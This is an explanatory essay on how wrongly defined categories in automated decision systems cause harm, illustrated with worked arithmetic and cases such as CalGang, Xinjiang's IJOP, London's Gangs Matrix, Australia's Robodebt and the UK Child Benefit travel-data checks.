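# Harms from wrongly defined categories in automated decision systems

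## What a category is in an automated decision, and how it can be wrong

An automated decision system is software that sorts people or things into categories and acts on the result, or prompts a person to act. Welfare agencies use such systems to pick out claimants they suspect of fraud, social media companies use them to find posts they consider harmful, and employers use them to decide whom to interview. The action depends on the category, so a claimant whom the software classes as fraudulent may receive a demand for repayment before any official has looked at the case.

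An automated decision can be wrong because the software is broken, because it works but predicts poorly, or because the category is wrongly defined. If an agency defines "fraudulent" broadly enough to include many honest claimants, software that applies the definition correctly can still bill honest people. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, an opinion piece on welfare and hiring software, argues that marginalised communities have most to fear from systems that work "exactly as designed".

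### From purpose to action

Suppose a transport authority loses money to passengers who dodge the fare. Fares depend on distance, so passengers tap a card at the entry gate and again at the exit, and someone who leaves without tapping pays too little. The authority decides to fine these passengers automatically. Seven links connect that aim to a fine, and other automated decisions have the same seven, whether or not anyone writes them down.

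| Link | Meaning | In the transport example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the organisation wants to achieve | Recover money lost to fare dodgers |
| Construct | The quality in the world that the category should pick out, and that justifies the action | Deliberate fare evasion |
| Operational definition | The rule or measurement that in practice decides who falls into the category | More than two journeys in a month with a tap at entry and none at exit |
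| Data | The records to which the system applies the definition | Gate logs |
| Score or rule | The calculation that turns a person's records into a number or a yes or no | A monthly count of incomplete journeys for each card |
| Threshold | The score or quantity above which a case goes into the category | Two |
| Action | What the organisation then does to the people in the category | A fine of €100 |

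An operational definition can fail to match its construct in many ways. Evasion depends on intent, which a gate log doesn't record. The authority therefore has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a construct nobody can observe directly. Its proxy assumes that people who repeatedly fail to tap out mean to cheat. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms studied in research on algorithmic fairness result directly from mismatches between constructs and their operational definitions. One of their examples is income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. Income distinguishes a chief executive from a barista, but it misplaces an artist who has a large fortune and small earnings.

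In the transport example, an official writes the definition down. In machine learning, the definition is harder to find because nobody states it as a rule. Developers supply past cases, each with a label, which is the recorded value that the model learns to predict and that they usually test it against. The software then finds which features of a case go with which label, so choosing the label largely determines the definition. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants personable sales staff. Personableness is hard to specify and harder to measure, so the employer may settle for sales figures and look for good employees by predicting their sales.

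Passi and Barocas also drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, and found that the definition of a problem remained open to negotiation as the work went on. People rarely settled it with ethical considerations explicitly in mind. One team is limited evidence about an industry, but the pressure to ask a question that the available data can answer is hardly unique to one firm.

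### Three different faults

Defective software or bad data entry can put the wrong people into a category even when its definition is sound. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, made branch accounts show losses that had never occurred. It also found that many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted and many thousands more were wrongly held responsible for the missing money. Action against a postmaster might have been justified if the losses had been real.

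A classification error occurs when a system misapplies its own operational definition. COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, counts as reoffending "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", according to the documentation that Jacobs and Wallach cite. If COMPAS gives a defendant a high score and the police do not arrest them in that time, the prediction was wrong by the tool's own standard. Developers can count such errors and can often reduce them with more data or a better model.

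If the police arrest a defendant within two years for something he did not do, the tool's standard treats a high score for him as correct. It also treats a low score as correct for a burglar who never got caught. A judge keeps a defendant in custody because of the crimes he might commit, but the definition measures arrests. This category is mis-specified, meaning that its operational definition picks out something materially different from the construct that justifies the action. It is hard to say how different the two are here, since nobody has a full record of crimes. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022) cite a large body of research that finds racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates. They conclude that a model may look accurate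 at predicting re-arrest and be quite inaccurate at predicting crime.

A category can be mis-specified without machine learning, or even a prediction. According to a Human Rights Watch report that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window that opened when the claimant applied. Somebody paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit as a result. Both payments were real and the addition was correct, but the system defined monthly income as the wages that arrived in the window, which fails for people whose paydays move.

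### What an accuracy score measures

To continue the earlier example with invented numbers, the transport authority has 50,000 passengers, and its rule flags 1,000 of them in one month. An auditor checks every card by hand and finds that all 1,000 have more than two incomplete journeys and that none of the other 49,000 do. The rule's accuracy against the label is therefore 100%.

Suppose the auditor could also learn what each passenger had intended, and found that only 400 of the 1,000 were dodging the fare. The other 600 forgot to tap, or walked out through a gate that staff had propped open at rush hour. Precision, the share of flagged cases to which the construct actually applies, is therefore 40%. Although the software performed flawlessly, the authority has taken €60,000 from people who did nothing to deserve it.

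Better software cannot fix a wrong definition. Let D = 1 if the system flags a person, Y = 1 if the person meets the operational definition, and C = 1 if the person has the quality that justifies the penalty. Accuracy against the label is P(D = Y), the share of people for whom the flag and the definition agree. Precision against the construct is P(C = 1 | D = 1), the share of flagged people who have the quality. With perfect accuracy, D equals Y for everybody, so precision becomes P(C = 1 | Y = 1), which depends only on how well the definition picks out people with the quality. To raise it, the authority must change the definition or look further into each case before it acts.

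Accuracy can look high even when it is measured against the right construct. If another 200 passengers dodge the fare by jumping the gates, leaving no record, there are 600 dodgers among 50,000 passengers, a base rate (the share of a population to which the construct truly applies) of 1.2%. The rule is wrong about 800 people, the 600 it fines unjustly and the 200 it misses. It is right about the other 49,200, so its accuracy against the construct is 98.4%. This figure is high because most passengers pay, and each one the rule leaves alone counts as a correct decision. For someone who has been fined, the figure that matters is the 40% of fined passengers who actually dodged the fare.

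In practice the auditor usually has no column for C. Developers tend to test a model on cases labelled by the same process as the cases they trained it on. Passi and Barocas point out that when both sets contain the same wrong labels, the test cannot show when the model is making mistakes. A test can also miss defective data if testers take their answers from the faulty database. But checking the records against the facts they describe, such as the cash in a branch, exposes defective data but not a mis-specified category, because the records in that case are true.

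Tests for bias can also miss a wrong definition, since it may be equally wrong for every group. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, observes that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Coston and colleagues treat validity, roughly whether a system predicts what its makers think it predicts, as a precondition for judging fairness. That seems right, because equal error rates mean little if the errors are measured against the wrong outcome.

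### Where these ideas come from

Psychologists faced this problem by the 1950s, because they wanted to test for traits that have no agreed measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it claims to capture. They imagine a researcher who checks whether a dot-counting test detects "compulsive rigidity" by comparing the results with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist finds one patient easy-going, but rates him "rigid" because he leans over to straighten a desk blotter. The test may be at least as good a guide to rigidity as this rating. In machine learning, the psychiatrist's rating would be called a label, and treating it as the standard does not make it more valid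 than the test.

Cronbach and Meehl thought that a measurement can become better than the crude standard it started from, if people keep collecting different kinds of evidence. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch, were steadier, and eventually fitted a theory of heat.

The sociologist Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963), a study of deviance, that a deviant is a person to whom others have successfully applied that label. Some people labeled deviant have broken no rule, and many rule-breakers are never labeled. Becker cited studies in which, among boys picked up by the police for the same infraction, middle-class boys were less likely than boys from slum areas to be taken to the station or booked. A model trained on those bookings would learn patterns in police decisions as well as in the boys' behavior.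 Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made a related argument about record-keeping in 1999, that apparently technical choices about how to name things and store data are political. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate their point with a website that requires users to pick "Male" or "Female" before they can open an account.

Barocas and Selbst (2016) later examined data mining under American discrimination law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. Barocas had previewed the argument for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in the *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). They explained that an employer who wants software to find "good" applicants must first define "good" as something specific and measurable, and that reasonable people will disagree about how. Data scientists call the chosen quantity the target variable. Different target variables can disadvantage legally protected groups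 to different degrees, so the choice matters legally before anyone trains a model.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021) applied the psychologists' tools to this problem, and other researchers have taken up their vocabulary. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list "target-construct mismatch" among the recurring shortcomings of predictive decision systems, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models used as judges in evaluations.

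### When an imperfect definition is good enough

A sceptic can reply that every category is imperfect, including the ones human officials use. Jacobs and Wallach accept this. They treat construct validity as a matter of degree, and note that even measuring a person's height requires a decision about shoes and hair. Barocas and Selbst read American employment law as allowing a hiring test that is predictive but imperfect. Occasional errors therefore prove very little against a definition.

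How precise a category needs to be depends on the action, because some actions do more harm than others when they misfire. Let p be the precision of the category, B the good done by acting on a person who has the quality, and H the harm done by acting on one who lacks it. Acting does more good than harm when pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(B + H). Suppose the transport authority sends a polite reminder to tap out, and a needless reminder does a twentieth as much harm as a useful one does good. Precision of about 5% is then enough. If it imposes a fine instead, and an unjust fine does four times as much harm as a deserved one does good, it needs precision of 80%. The rule's 40% precision therefore easily justifies the reminder but falls far short of justifying the fine.

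The weights are made up, and anyone who believes that nobody should be fined for an offence they did not commit will refuse to assign H a value. That objection only strengthens the case against the fine. People can also answer the letter, an advantage the formula leaves out, and their answers may contain the evidence about intent that the gate log lacks.

Many American school districts have used "value-added" models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach describe the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A head teacher might still use such an unstable score to choose which classrooms to visit, but districts have used these scores to decide who keeps a job, often without giving teachers any way to contest the result. Under Jacobs and Wallach's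 test, a measurement should not be used in a context where it would compromise values that people wish to uphold, whatever its merits elsewhere.

Improving a category's definition will not satisfy a critic who rejects the system's purpose. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would be just if it showed no racial disparity, and notes that people have long disputed whether the state may detain someone for a crime they have yet to commit. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. By one account, a university can split a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four discounts for wealthier students who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and collect an extra $240,000 over four years. A critic could object to this use of scholarship money even if the model of how students respond to price measures exactly what the university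 wants to know.

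## Defining "deviant" by lists of indicators

Police cannot look up whether someone is an extremist, a gang member or a suspicious character the way they can look up an age or address. An agency that wants its officers to act on such a category usually writes a list of indicators, which are observable traits or events that its staff believe go with the category. The list and a rule for combining its items become the operational definition.

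### From a vague word to a checklist

CalGang is a database in which Californian law enforcement agencies share information about people they suspect of belonging to gangs. It listed more than 150,000 people in November 2015. A committee of officers and staff from the agencies that run the database wrote its ten criteria. The committee gave no public notice of its meetings and took no public testimony, according to the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016).

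When an officer stops someone in the street or books him into jail, the officer checks him against the criteria and can enter him as a gang member if he meets any two. If he admits membership in an interview about where to house him in jail, that alone is enough. Agencies can also enter someone as an "affiliate" if he associates with known gang members and an officer suspects him of involvement in crime. A record lapses after five years, but the five years start again if an agency adds further criteria.

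The table gives the share of first entries in which agencies used each criterion. The last column gives the number of entries for which auditors found no adequate support in the agencies' files, out of those they checked.

| Criterion | Used at first entry | Unsupported entries |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted being a gang member | 58% | 31 of 136 |
| Seen with documented gang members | 44% | 28 of 98 |
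| Has gang tattoos | 43% | 16 of 104 |
| Seen frequenting gang areas | 30% | 6 of 63 |
| Seen in gang dress | 25% | 7 of 33 |
| Admission in a custody interview | 24% | 3 of 35 |
| Arrested for an offence consistent with gang activity | 11% | 29 of 70 |
| Seen displaying gang symbols or hand signs | 7% | 3 of 12 |
| Named by a reliable informant | 6% | 8 of 11 |
| Named by an untested informant | 1% | 0 of 1 |

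Only the arrest criterion requires even an allegation of a specific crime, and agencies used it in about one in nine first entries. Someone whose tattoo and presence in a particular district both count as indicators can qualify without breaking any law.

Agencies combine indicators in different ways. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, a single indicator can lead an official to visit a person's home. A points score gives each indicator a weight and sets a threshold for the total, so strong evidence, such as a confession, can count for more than weak evidence, such as wearing a hat.

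### The arithmetic of long lists

Every item on a list may be a sensible clue, and the list as a whole may still catch most of the population. Suppose an agency uses 20 traits, that each occurs in 10% of innocent people, and that having one trait makes a person no more or less likely to have another. If any two traits suffice, the share of innocent people who qualify is

1 − 0.9²⁰ − (20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹) ≈ 1 − 0.12 − 0.27 = 0.61.

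About 12% of people have none of the traits and 27% have exactly one, which leaves 61% with two or more. With a list of ten such traits, 26% would have two or more, so adding ten more plausible traits more than doubles the number of innocent people flagged. If 1% of the population are gang members, and all of them have at least two of the 20 traits, about 1.6% of the people flagged are gang members.

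Real traits are rarely independent. The average person in this example has two traits whether or not the traits are correlated, but correlation changes how they are distributed across people. In the extreme case, the same 10% of the population has all 20 traits and everyone else has none, so only that 10% qualifies.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose a fifth of the population lives in a district where each trait occurs in 30% of innocent people, and each occurs in 5% of innocent people elsewhere. The overall rate for each trait is still 10%. If the traits are independent within each area, about 41% of innocent people now qualify, down from 61%, but this includes 99% of those in the district and 26% of those outside it. Requiring three traits mostly helps people outside the district, who were already at lower risk. The share who qualify falls to 8% outside the district but is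 still 96% inside it.

These rates are invented, and a list of rarer traits would do less damage, but the clustering is plausible. A teenager who lives in what the police call a gang area will be seen frequenting it, will probably know documented members from school, and may dress like his neighbours. His address alone can therefore lead him to meet three of CalGang's criteria. The California State Auditor cites academic work suggesting that young people in such neighbourhoods may find it hard to avoid meeting the criteria. The association criterion makes this worse as the database grows, because each person added is another documented member whom friends can be seen with.

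### What the CalGang auditors could and couldn't find

The auditors reviewed the CalGang records of 100 people listed by four agencies and looked for field notes, arrest reports and interview records to support 563 criteria entries. They found inadequate support for 131 entries (23%) and concluded that 13 of the 100 people should not have been in the database.

The Sonoma County Sheriff's Office had entered one man in the database partly because he supposedly admitted gang membership at the jail. According to the interview record, he had denied being a current member and had asked not to be housed with that gang. The only criterion with any support was association, based on an officer seeing him in the garage of a house that a documented gang member had left. In Los Angeles, an entry relied on a "reliable informant" whom the file never mentioned, and the database's administrator there explained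 that the reliable source would be the officer making the determination. When the auditors asked why Sonoma treated illegal possession of ammunition as a gang offence, its administrator replied that possession "by a gang member is a gang crime", which assumes the gang membership that the arrest was supposed to support.

Nearly all of this is classification error. The auditors accepted an officer's word that a tattoo, a jacket or a street was gang-related if the officer had written it down. Of the 100 people, 87 met CalGang's definition, but nobody knows how many of them belonged to a gang. The 13% error rate isn't statewide, because it comes from four agencies and Sonoma accounts for seven of the 13 people.

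The auditors also checked nine of the gangs. Agencies could show for only one that they had established a pattern of criminal activity before entering it in the system. The auditors followed up on the other eight and found that those groups did meet the definition of a gang at the time of the follow-up.

Three of the four agencies and the California Department of Justice accepted the recommendations. Sonoma rejected the findings, and its sheriff, Steve Freitas, told the auditors that his office had always run CalGang in an "appropriate and lawful" way, Courthouse News reported. A later state law, AB 90, required the Department of Justice to publish annual reports on the database, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendation 19 Responses*.

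### Everyday behaviour as evidence in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a policing system in Xinjiang, where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. It gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones, petrol stations and home visits, and flags people for officials to investigate. Outsiders knew little about its criteria until 2019, when Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* described the mobile app that officials use to receive its instructions. The organisation obtained a copy of the app and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. Without a password, the researchers could not log in or see live data. They reconstructed many of the app's forms and read the source code for others, but learned little about how the central system worked.

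The app prompts officials to investigate people who use an "unusual" amount of electricity, whose phones have gone "off-grid", or who have stayed abroad "for too long". For electricity, the official picks an explanation from a menu that includes renovation, new appliances and being a farmer, or marks the person as suspicious if there is "no explanation". The authorities also treat as suspicious 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, and behaviour such as avoiding the front door. Although officials claim the system is sophisticated, much of it appears to consist of simple if-then rules.

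Association plays an even larger part than in CalGang. The source code contains twelve named categories of "problematic" individual, and all of them consist of people related to someone else, such as someone who has a new phone number or someone who left the country three days ago.

The app shows whom officials investigate, but not whom they detain. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees in Aksu prefecture, in which officials had recorded a reason for each detention. Relatives abroad recognised 18 of the names, and two experts on Xinjiang judged the list authentic. Officials recorded that one woman, "Ms. T", had "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. When researchers rang the number, her sister answered. Officials gave terrorism or extremism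 as the reason for about 10% of the detainees, but did not allege that any of these people had committed, plotted, supported or incited violence. About four in five of this group were on the list because they were related to someone else whom the authorities had linked to terrorism or extremism.

The spreadsheet covers one part of one prefecture and only people whom officials detained, so it cannot show what share of flagged people went free. It is still hard to reconcile with the government's claim that the technology targets criminals "with precision".

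Chinese authorities justify the surveillance as a defence against separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has suffered attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, and the government said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there in five years. Human Rights Watch replies that China defines terrorism so broadly that wearing an "abnormal" beard is punishable, and concludes that countering genuine terrorism is not a central goal of the system. If that is right, the category is badly defined for its official purpose and better suited to finding people whose loyalty the state doubts.

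### The Gangs Matrix in London

London's Metropolitan Police launched the Gangs Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots. It labelled people "gang nominals" and gave each an automated green, amber or red ranking for violence. Amnesty International UK reported that the matrix listed 3,806 people in October 2017, the youngest aged 12.

For its 2018 report *Trapped in the Matrix*, Amnesty International UK interviewed more than 30 professionals from the police and other bodies that used the list, along with community members and young people. The researchers objected that the list stigmatised young black men for the music they listened to and their behaviour on social media. *MPS Gangs Matrix is 'counterproductive and racially discriminatory'* (Lander, 2018) reports that some officers had set up fake accounts to watch people online. Officers were also looking for signs of gang membership without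 a clear definition of a gang.

Amnesty found that Black people made up 78% of the list but, on the police's own figures, 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence. It also found that 40% of the people listed had no record of involvement in a violent offence in the past two years, according to the summary in Equally Ours' *Amnesty International report*. Neither figure is conclusive. Gang violence is only part of youth violence and its perpetrators might differ from the rest, while a list meant to prevent violence could reasonably include some people who have not yet committed any. But the police presented the Matrix as a tool for managing the risk of serious violence, and both figures are what one would expect if officers were adding people for signs of youth culture as well as signs of danger.

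Later in 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Matrix broke data protection law. Amnesty International UK said the investigation confirmed many of its findings. In 2022 the Metropolitan Police settled a legal challenge and accepted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully. In 2024 it replaced the Matrix with a Violence Harm Assessment, which concentrates on violent offending instead of gang membership. This focus is closer to the purpose that was supposed to justify the Matrix.

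### Getting off the list

The longer an agency keeps its observations, the more innocent people qualify. If an officer has a 2% chance each year of noting each of the 20 traits listed earlier about a given innocent person, 6% of innocent people will have two or more traits recorded in the past year. Counting the past five years raises this to 59%, and counting the past 20 years includes nearly everybody.

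CalGang's five-year limit therefore matters a great deal, and it usually worked. In 2014 agencies added 17,607 people to the database and 34,937 left it. All but 199 of those departures were scheduled purges, which suggests that hardly anyone left because an official had reviewed their record and found it wrong. When the purge date was wrong, there was little to catch the mistake. The California State Auditor found more than 600 people whose purge dates were beyond the five-year limit, over 250 of them by more than a century. It also found 42 people whose records showed them as under a year old when police entered them, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members".

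The Information Commissioner found that some London boroughs kept informal lists of people whom the police had already removed from the Matrix. In Aksu, officials detained a woman because she had gone to Kashgar once and stayed overnight in Hotan once, both in 2013. They detained a man partly because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s.

### Do the lists only guide attention?

Agencies commonly defend these lists by saying that officers use them to decide where to look and not to establish guilt. CalGang's users called it a "pointer system" because each entry refers to documents held elsewhere and officers must base any arrest or search warrant on those documents. CalGang's policy also forbade using the database as the basis for expert testimony or to screen job applicants. This defense is serious, because a list used only to choose which file to open can be useful at low precision,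 just as the transport authority could justify a reminder letter at 5% precision.

The defence holds only if people use the list that way. The California State Auditor found at least four appeal cases that cited CalGang to support expert opinions or official conclusions about gang membership, and one in which a jury apparently received a CalGang printout. Three agencies admitted using it for employment or military screening. The auditors did not think such uses were common, but a person who loses a job this way may never learn why. Even where state law required police to notify children and their parents before adding the child to CalGang, Los Angeles and Santa Ana failed to do so properly in more than 70% of the 129 juvenile records the auditors reviewed.

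London's police shared the Matrix with other authorities. Amnesty International UK described a young person who lost a college place after the college learned that he was listed. It also described a family who received a letter threatening eviction unless their son, who had been dead for more than a year, gave up his involvement with gangs.

In Xinjiang, officials are supposed to evaluate each person whom the IJOP flags before anyone decides on detention. One official told Human Rights Watch that when the authorities imposed arrest quotas, he and his colleagues detained drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with neighbours, and accused them of extremism. Later, he said, they were so exhausted by the number of checks that they asked leading questions and cleared almost everyone. In both periods the human check had become a formality, and what happened to a villager depended more on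 what the officials' superiors wanted that year than on anything the villager had done.

In 2025, the United States used a points score to identify people for removal, rather than just to guide attention. The Trump administration had invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to remove Venezuelans whom it accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Immigration officers filled in a form called the Alien Enemy Validation Guide and added up the points by hand. Eight points were enough to validate someone as a member. A tattoo that the officer thought denoted membership earned four points, as did insignia or clothing that the officer thought showed allegiance to the gang.

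The government told a federal court that officers had vetted each person carefully and had not relied on tattoos alone. The form also instructed officers to consult a supervisor and agency lawyers if all of a person's points came from symbols or associations. Lawyers for the Venezuelans answered that these tattoos and clothes were common among people with no link to the gang. If so, a man could reach eight points because the form counted his taste in fashion twice, once for tattoos and once for clothes. The government flew the first men to a prison in El Salvador before they had any real chance to dispute their scores. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the government must give people notice, and enough time to go to court, before removing them under the Act.

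## Treating a mismatch between records as a fact about a person

A gang database depends on officers recording what they see, but welfare and tax agencies can classify people by comparing records that different bodies already hold. If two records about a person differ, the agency may conclude that the person claimed too much, moved abroad or hid income.

### How record matching works

Suppose a council gives a tax discount to people who live alone and wants to find those who claim it dishonestly. Its computer links the list of discounts to the electoral register by address and picks out every address with both a discount and two registered adults, which a clerk could do more slowly with printed lists. Under the council's rule, each of these households counts as "not living alone", and the council withdraws the discount.

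The computer might misclassify someone by linking the wrong records, for example by confusing Flat 1 with Flat 11. Correctly linked records can also be misleading. A widow whose son moved out in March is entitled to her discount, but her address still has two names on the register because he hasn't yet registered elsewhere.

Even when few honest households have such a mismatch, they can outnumber the real cases. Suppose 10,000 households have the discount, 200 of them cheat, and 150 of the cheats have a second name on the register. If one honest household in 50 also has a second name, 196 innocent households are flagged too, and they make up 57% of the total flagged. Checking another record, such as whether the second adult pays tax at a different address, might clear half of the innocent households, which would reduce their share to 40%.

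Governments in Australia, Britain and South Africa have all used this method on a much larger scale.

| Programme | Records compared | Discrepancy | Status assigned | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Annual pay and fortnightly declarations of income | Average pay is higher than declared pay | Overpaid | The person earned the money before claiming |
| Child Benefit, UK | Claimants and airline passenger data | A departure has no recorded return | Moved abroad | The person came home by ferry |
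| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa | Applicants and their bank accounts | Deposits exceed a monthly limit | Has income | A relative sent a gift |

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the claimant earned in that fortnight. But employers gave the Tax Office a total for the year. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared these totals with the earnings claimants had reported. Where the figures differed, it asked claimants to explain, sometimes years later. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, the computer spread their pay evenly over the period their employer had reported, often the whole year, and recalculated their benefit.

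Suppose a builder earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other 13. He truthfully declares no income while he is on benefit, and his employer truthfully reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which he earned nothing.

The real benefit rules were more complicated, but suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 that a claimant earns in a fortnight. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would then reduce the benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450. Over 13 fortnights the builder appears to owe A$5,850, though he owes nothing.

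If R(y) is the reduction for a fortnight's income y, and ȳ is the average income, averaging misstates the reduction for each fortnight by R(ȳ) − R(y). The error is zero for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people often claim unemployment benefit because their pay has just stopped. Averaging can also hide a real debt. A cleaner who claims all year and earns A$200 every other fortnight should lose A$50 of benefit in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$650 in total. Her average income is A$100 a fortnight, so averaging deducts nothing, even if she declared none of her income.

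A gap between the two records was still a fair reason to ask questions, since some claimants had under-declared their pay. An investigator could have asked the employer for fortnightly figures. Instead, the government left claimants to disprove a debt calculated from their average pay.

In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income could not establish that one claimant, Deanna Amato, owed a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the commission found that Cabinet approved the scheme the next year without knowing of this advice.

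Bernard Murphy, the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Under the settlement, the government paid A$112 million in addition to refunding the money and cancelling the remaining debts. Claimants later reopened the case because of the commission's evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

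### Flights without a recorded return

Britain's Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, until the child is 16. If the family emigrates without telling HMRC, payments can continue for years. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office to compare its claimants with airline passenger data and identify anyone who had apparently been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

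Airlines collect these data before departure, so the data include people who booked a flight but never boarded. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the Home Office warned HMRC that it could not use the data alone to decide where somebody lived.

The 12-week limit does not protect someone whose return is missing from the data. If a mother flies to Spain for a week and comes home by ferry, her holiday will appear to have lasted 12 weeks once 12 weeks have passed. Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks* quotes HMRC as saying that payments may stop after eight weeks abroad, so the limit allows an extra four weeks, but even a six-month limit would only have delayed the mistake.

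HMRC tested the idea in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Staff removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death, and another 527 because payroll tax records showed the person was still working in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. It judged 2,245 of them ineligible, which is 61% of those whose payments it suspended and 54% of all the matches it investigated, including the 527 cleared through payroll records.

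The match was therefore informative, since HMRC found 54% of the matches ineligible in this way, compared with about 1% of the whole sample. The travel data were misleading for only about 1% of eligible claimants, but these claimants made up the other 46% of the matches because far more claimants were eligible than ineligible.

### What changed after the pilot

HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. They weren't available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It decided the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved the check to the end of the process. It also began sending people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page form with 73 questions instead of the previous letter. Staff agreed both changes at a workshop, and no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole.

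The Home Office also accidentally searched five years of travel instead of the 12 months it had used in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun. The longer search made HMRC more likely to question a parent about an absence that ended before the child was born.

By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who did not board her flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, and another who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

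HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because its staff suspended each payment by hand. But staff who suspend every payment the match flags add little judgement of their own. In the pilot, staff had spared people by reading their payroll records, a step HMRC had since removed. In the week beginning 20 October alone, staff opened 5,240 enquiries.

### How many families were eligible?

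Official counts of the eligible claimants have varied by thousands. In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that it had restored payments to 17,048 people by the end of December and had found just under 5% of the claimants ineligible, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). HMRC's chief executive later wrote to MPs with a revised figure of 12,800 eligible claimants for the same date (Marks, 2026).

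| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, first version | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 | PublicTechnology |
| End of December 2025, revised | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Marks |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 | National Audit Office |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | Marks |

HMRC attributed the revision to recording errors. It had included cases that staff had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises a letter HMRC sent to MPs in March.

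Even a correct count in December would have made the scheme look worse than it was. Eligible parents had good reason to reply quickly because HMRC had stopped their money, but HMRC had to wait for a deadline to pass before it could close the cases of people who never replied. In the revised figures, 8% of the cases HMRC had closed by December were ineligible, compared with 41% by February and 39% by July.

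The National Audit Office's press release, by contrast, understated how many eligible claimants had lost their payments without warning, putting the number at "over 8000". That figure apparently covers only the 8,829 people whom HMRC cleared after an enquiry. Another 5,327 also lost their payments without warning and got them back after HMRC belatedly checked payroll records. The better total is therefore the 14,156 in the full report, or 59% of those suspended.

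The auditors put the ineligible share of investigated matches at 38%, down from 54% in the pilot. HMRC thinks the share fell because, once the complaints began, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors agreed that this probably made it easier to pass. If so, some of the 14,156 may not have been entitled to the money. The missing payroll check can't explain the fall in the ineligible share, because both percentages include the people whom payroll records cleared.

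But the ineligible group may include some families who were entitled. HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond and had closed nearly every case as either eligible or ineligible, so the ineligible group must include people who never answered. Not responding is some evidence that a person has left the country, but a person might also not respond because they had moved house or couldn't face 73 questions. In the pilot, claimants overturned about 14% of ineligibility findings on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

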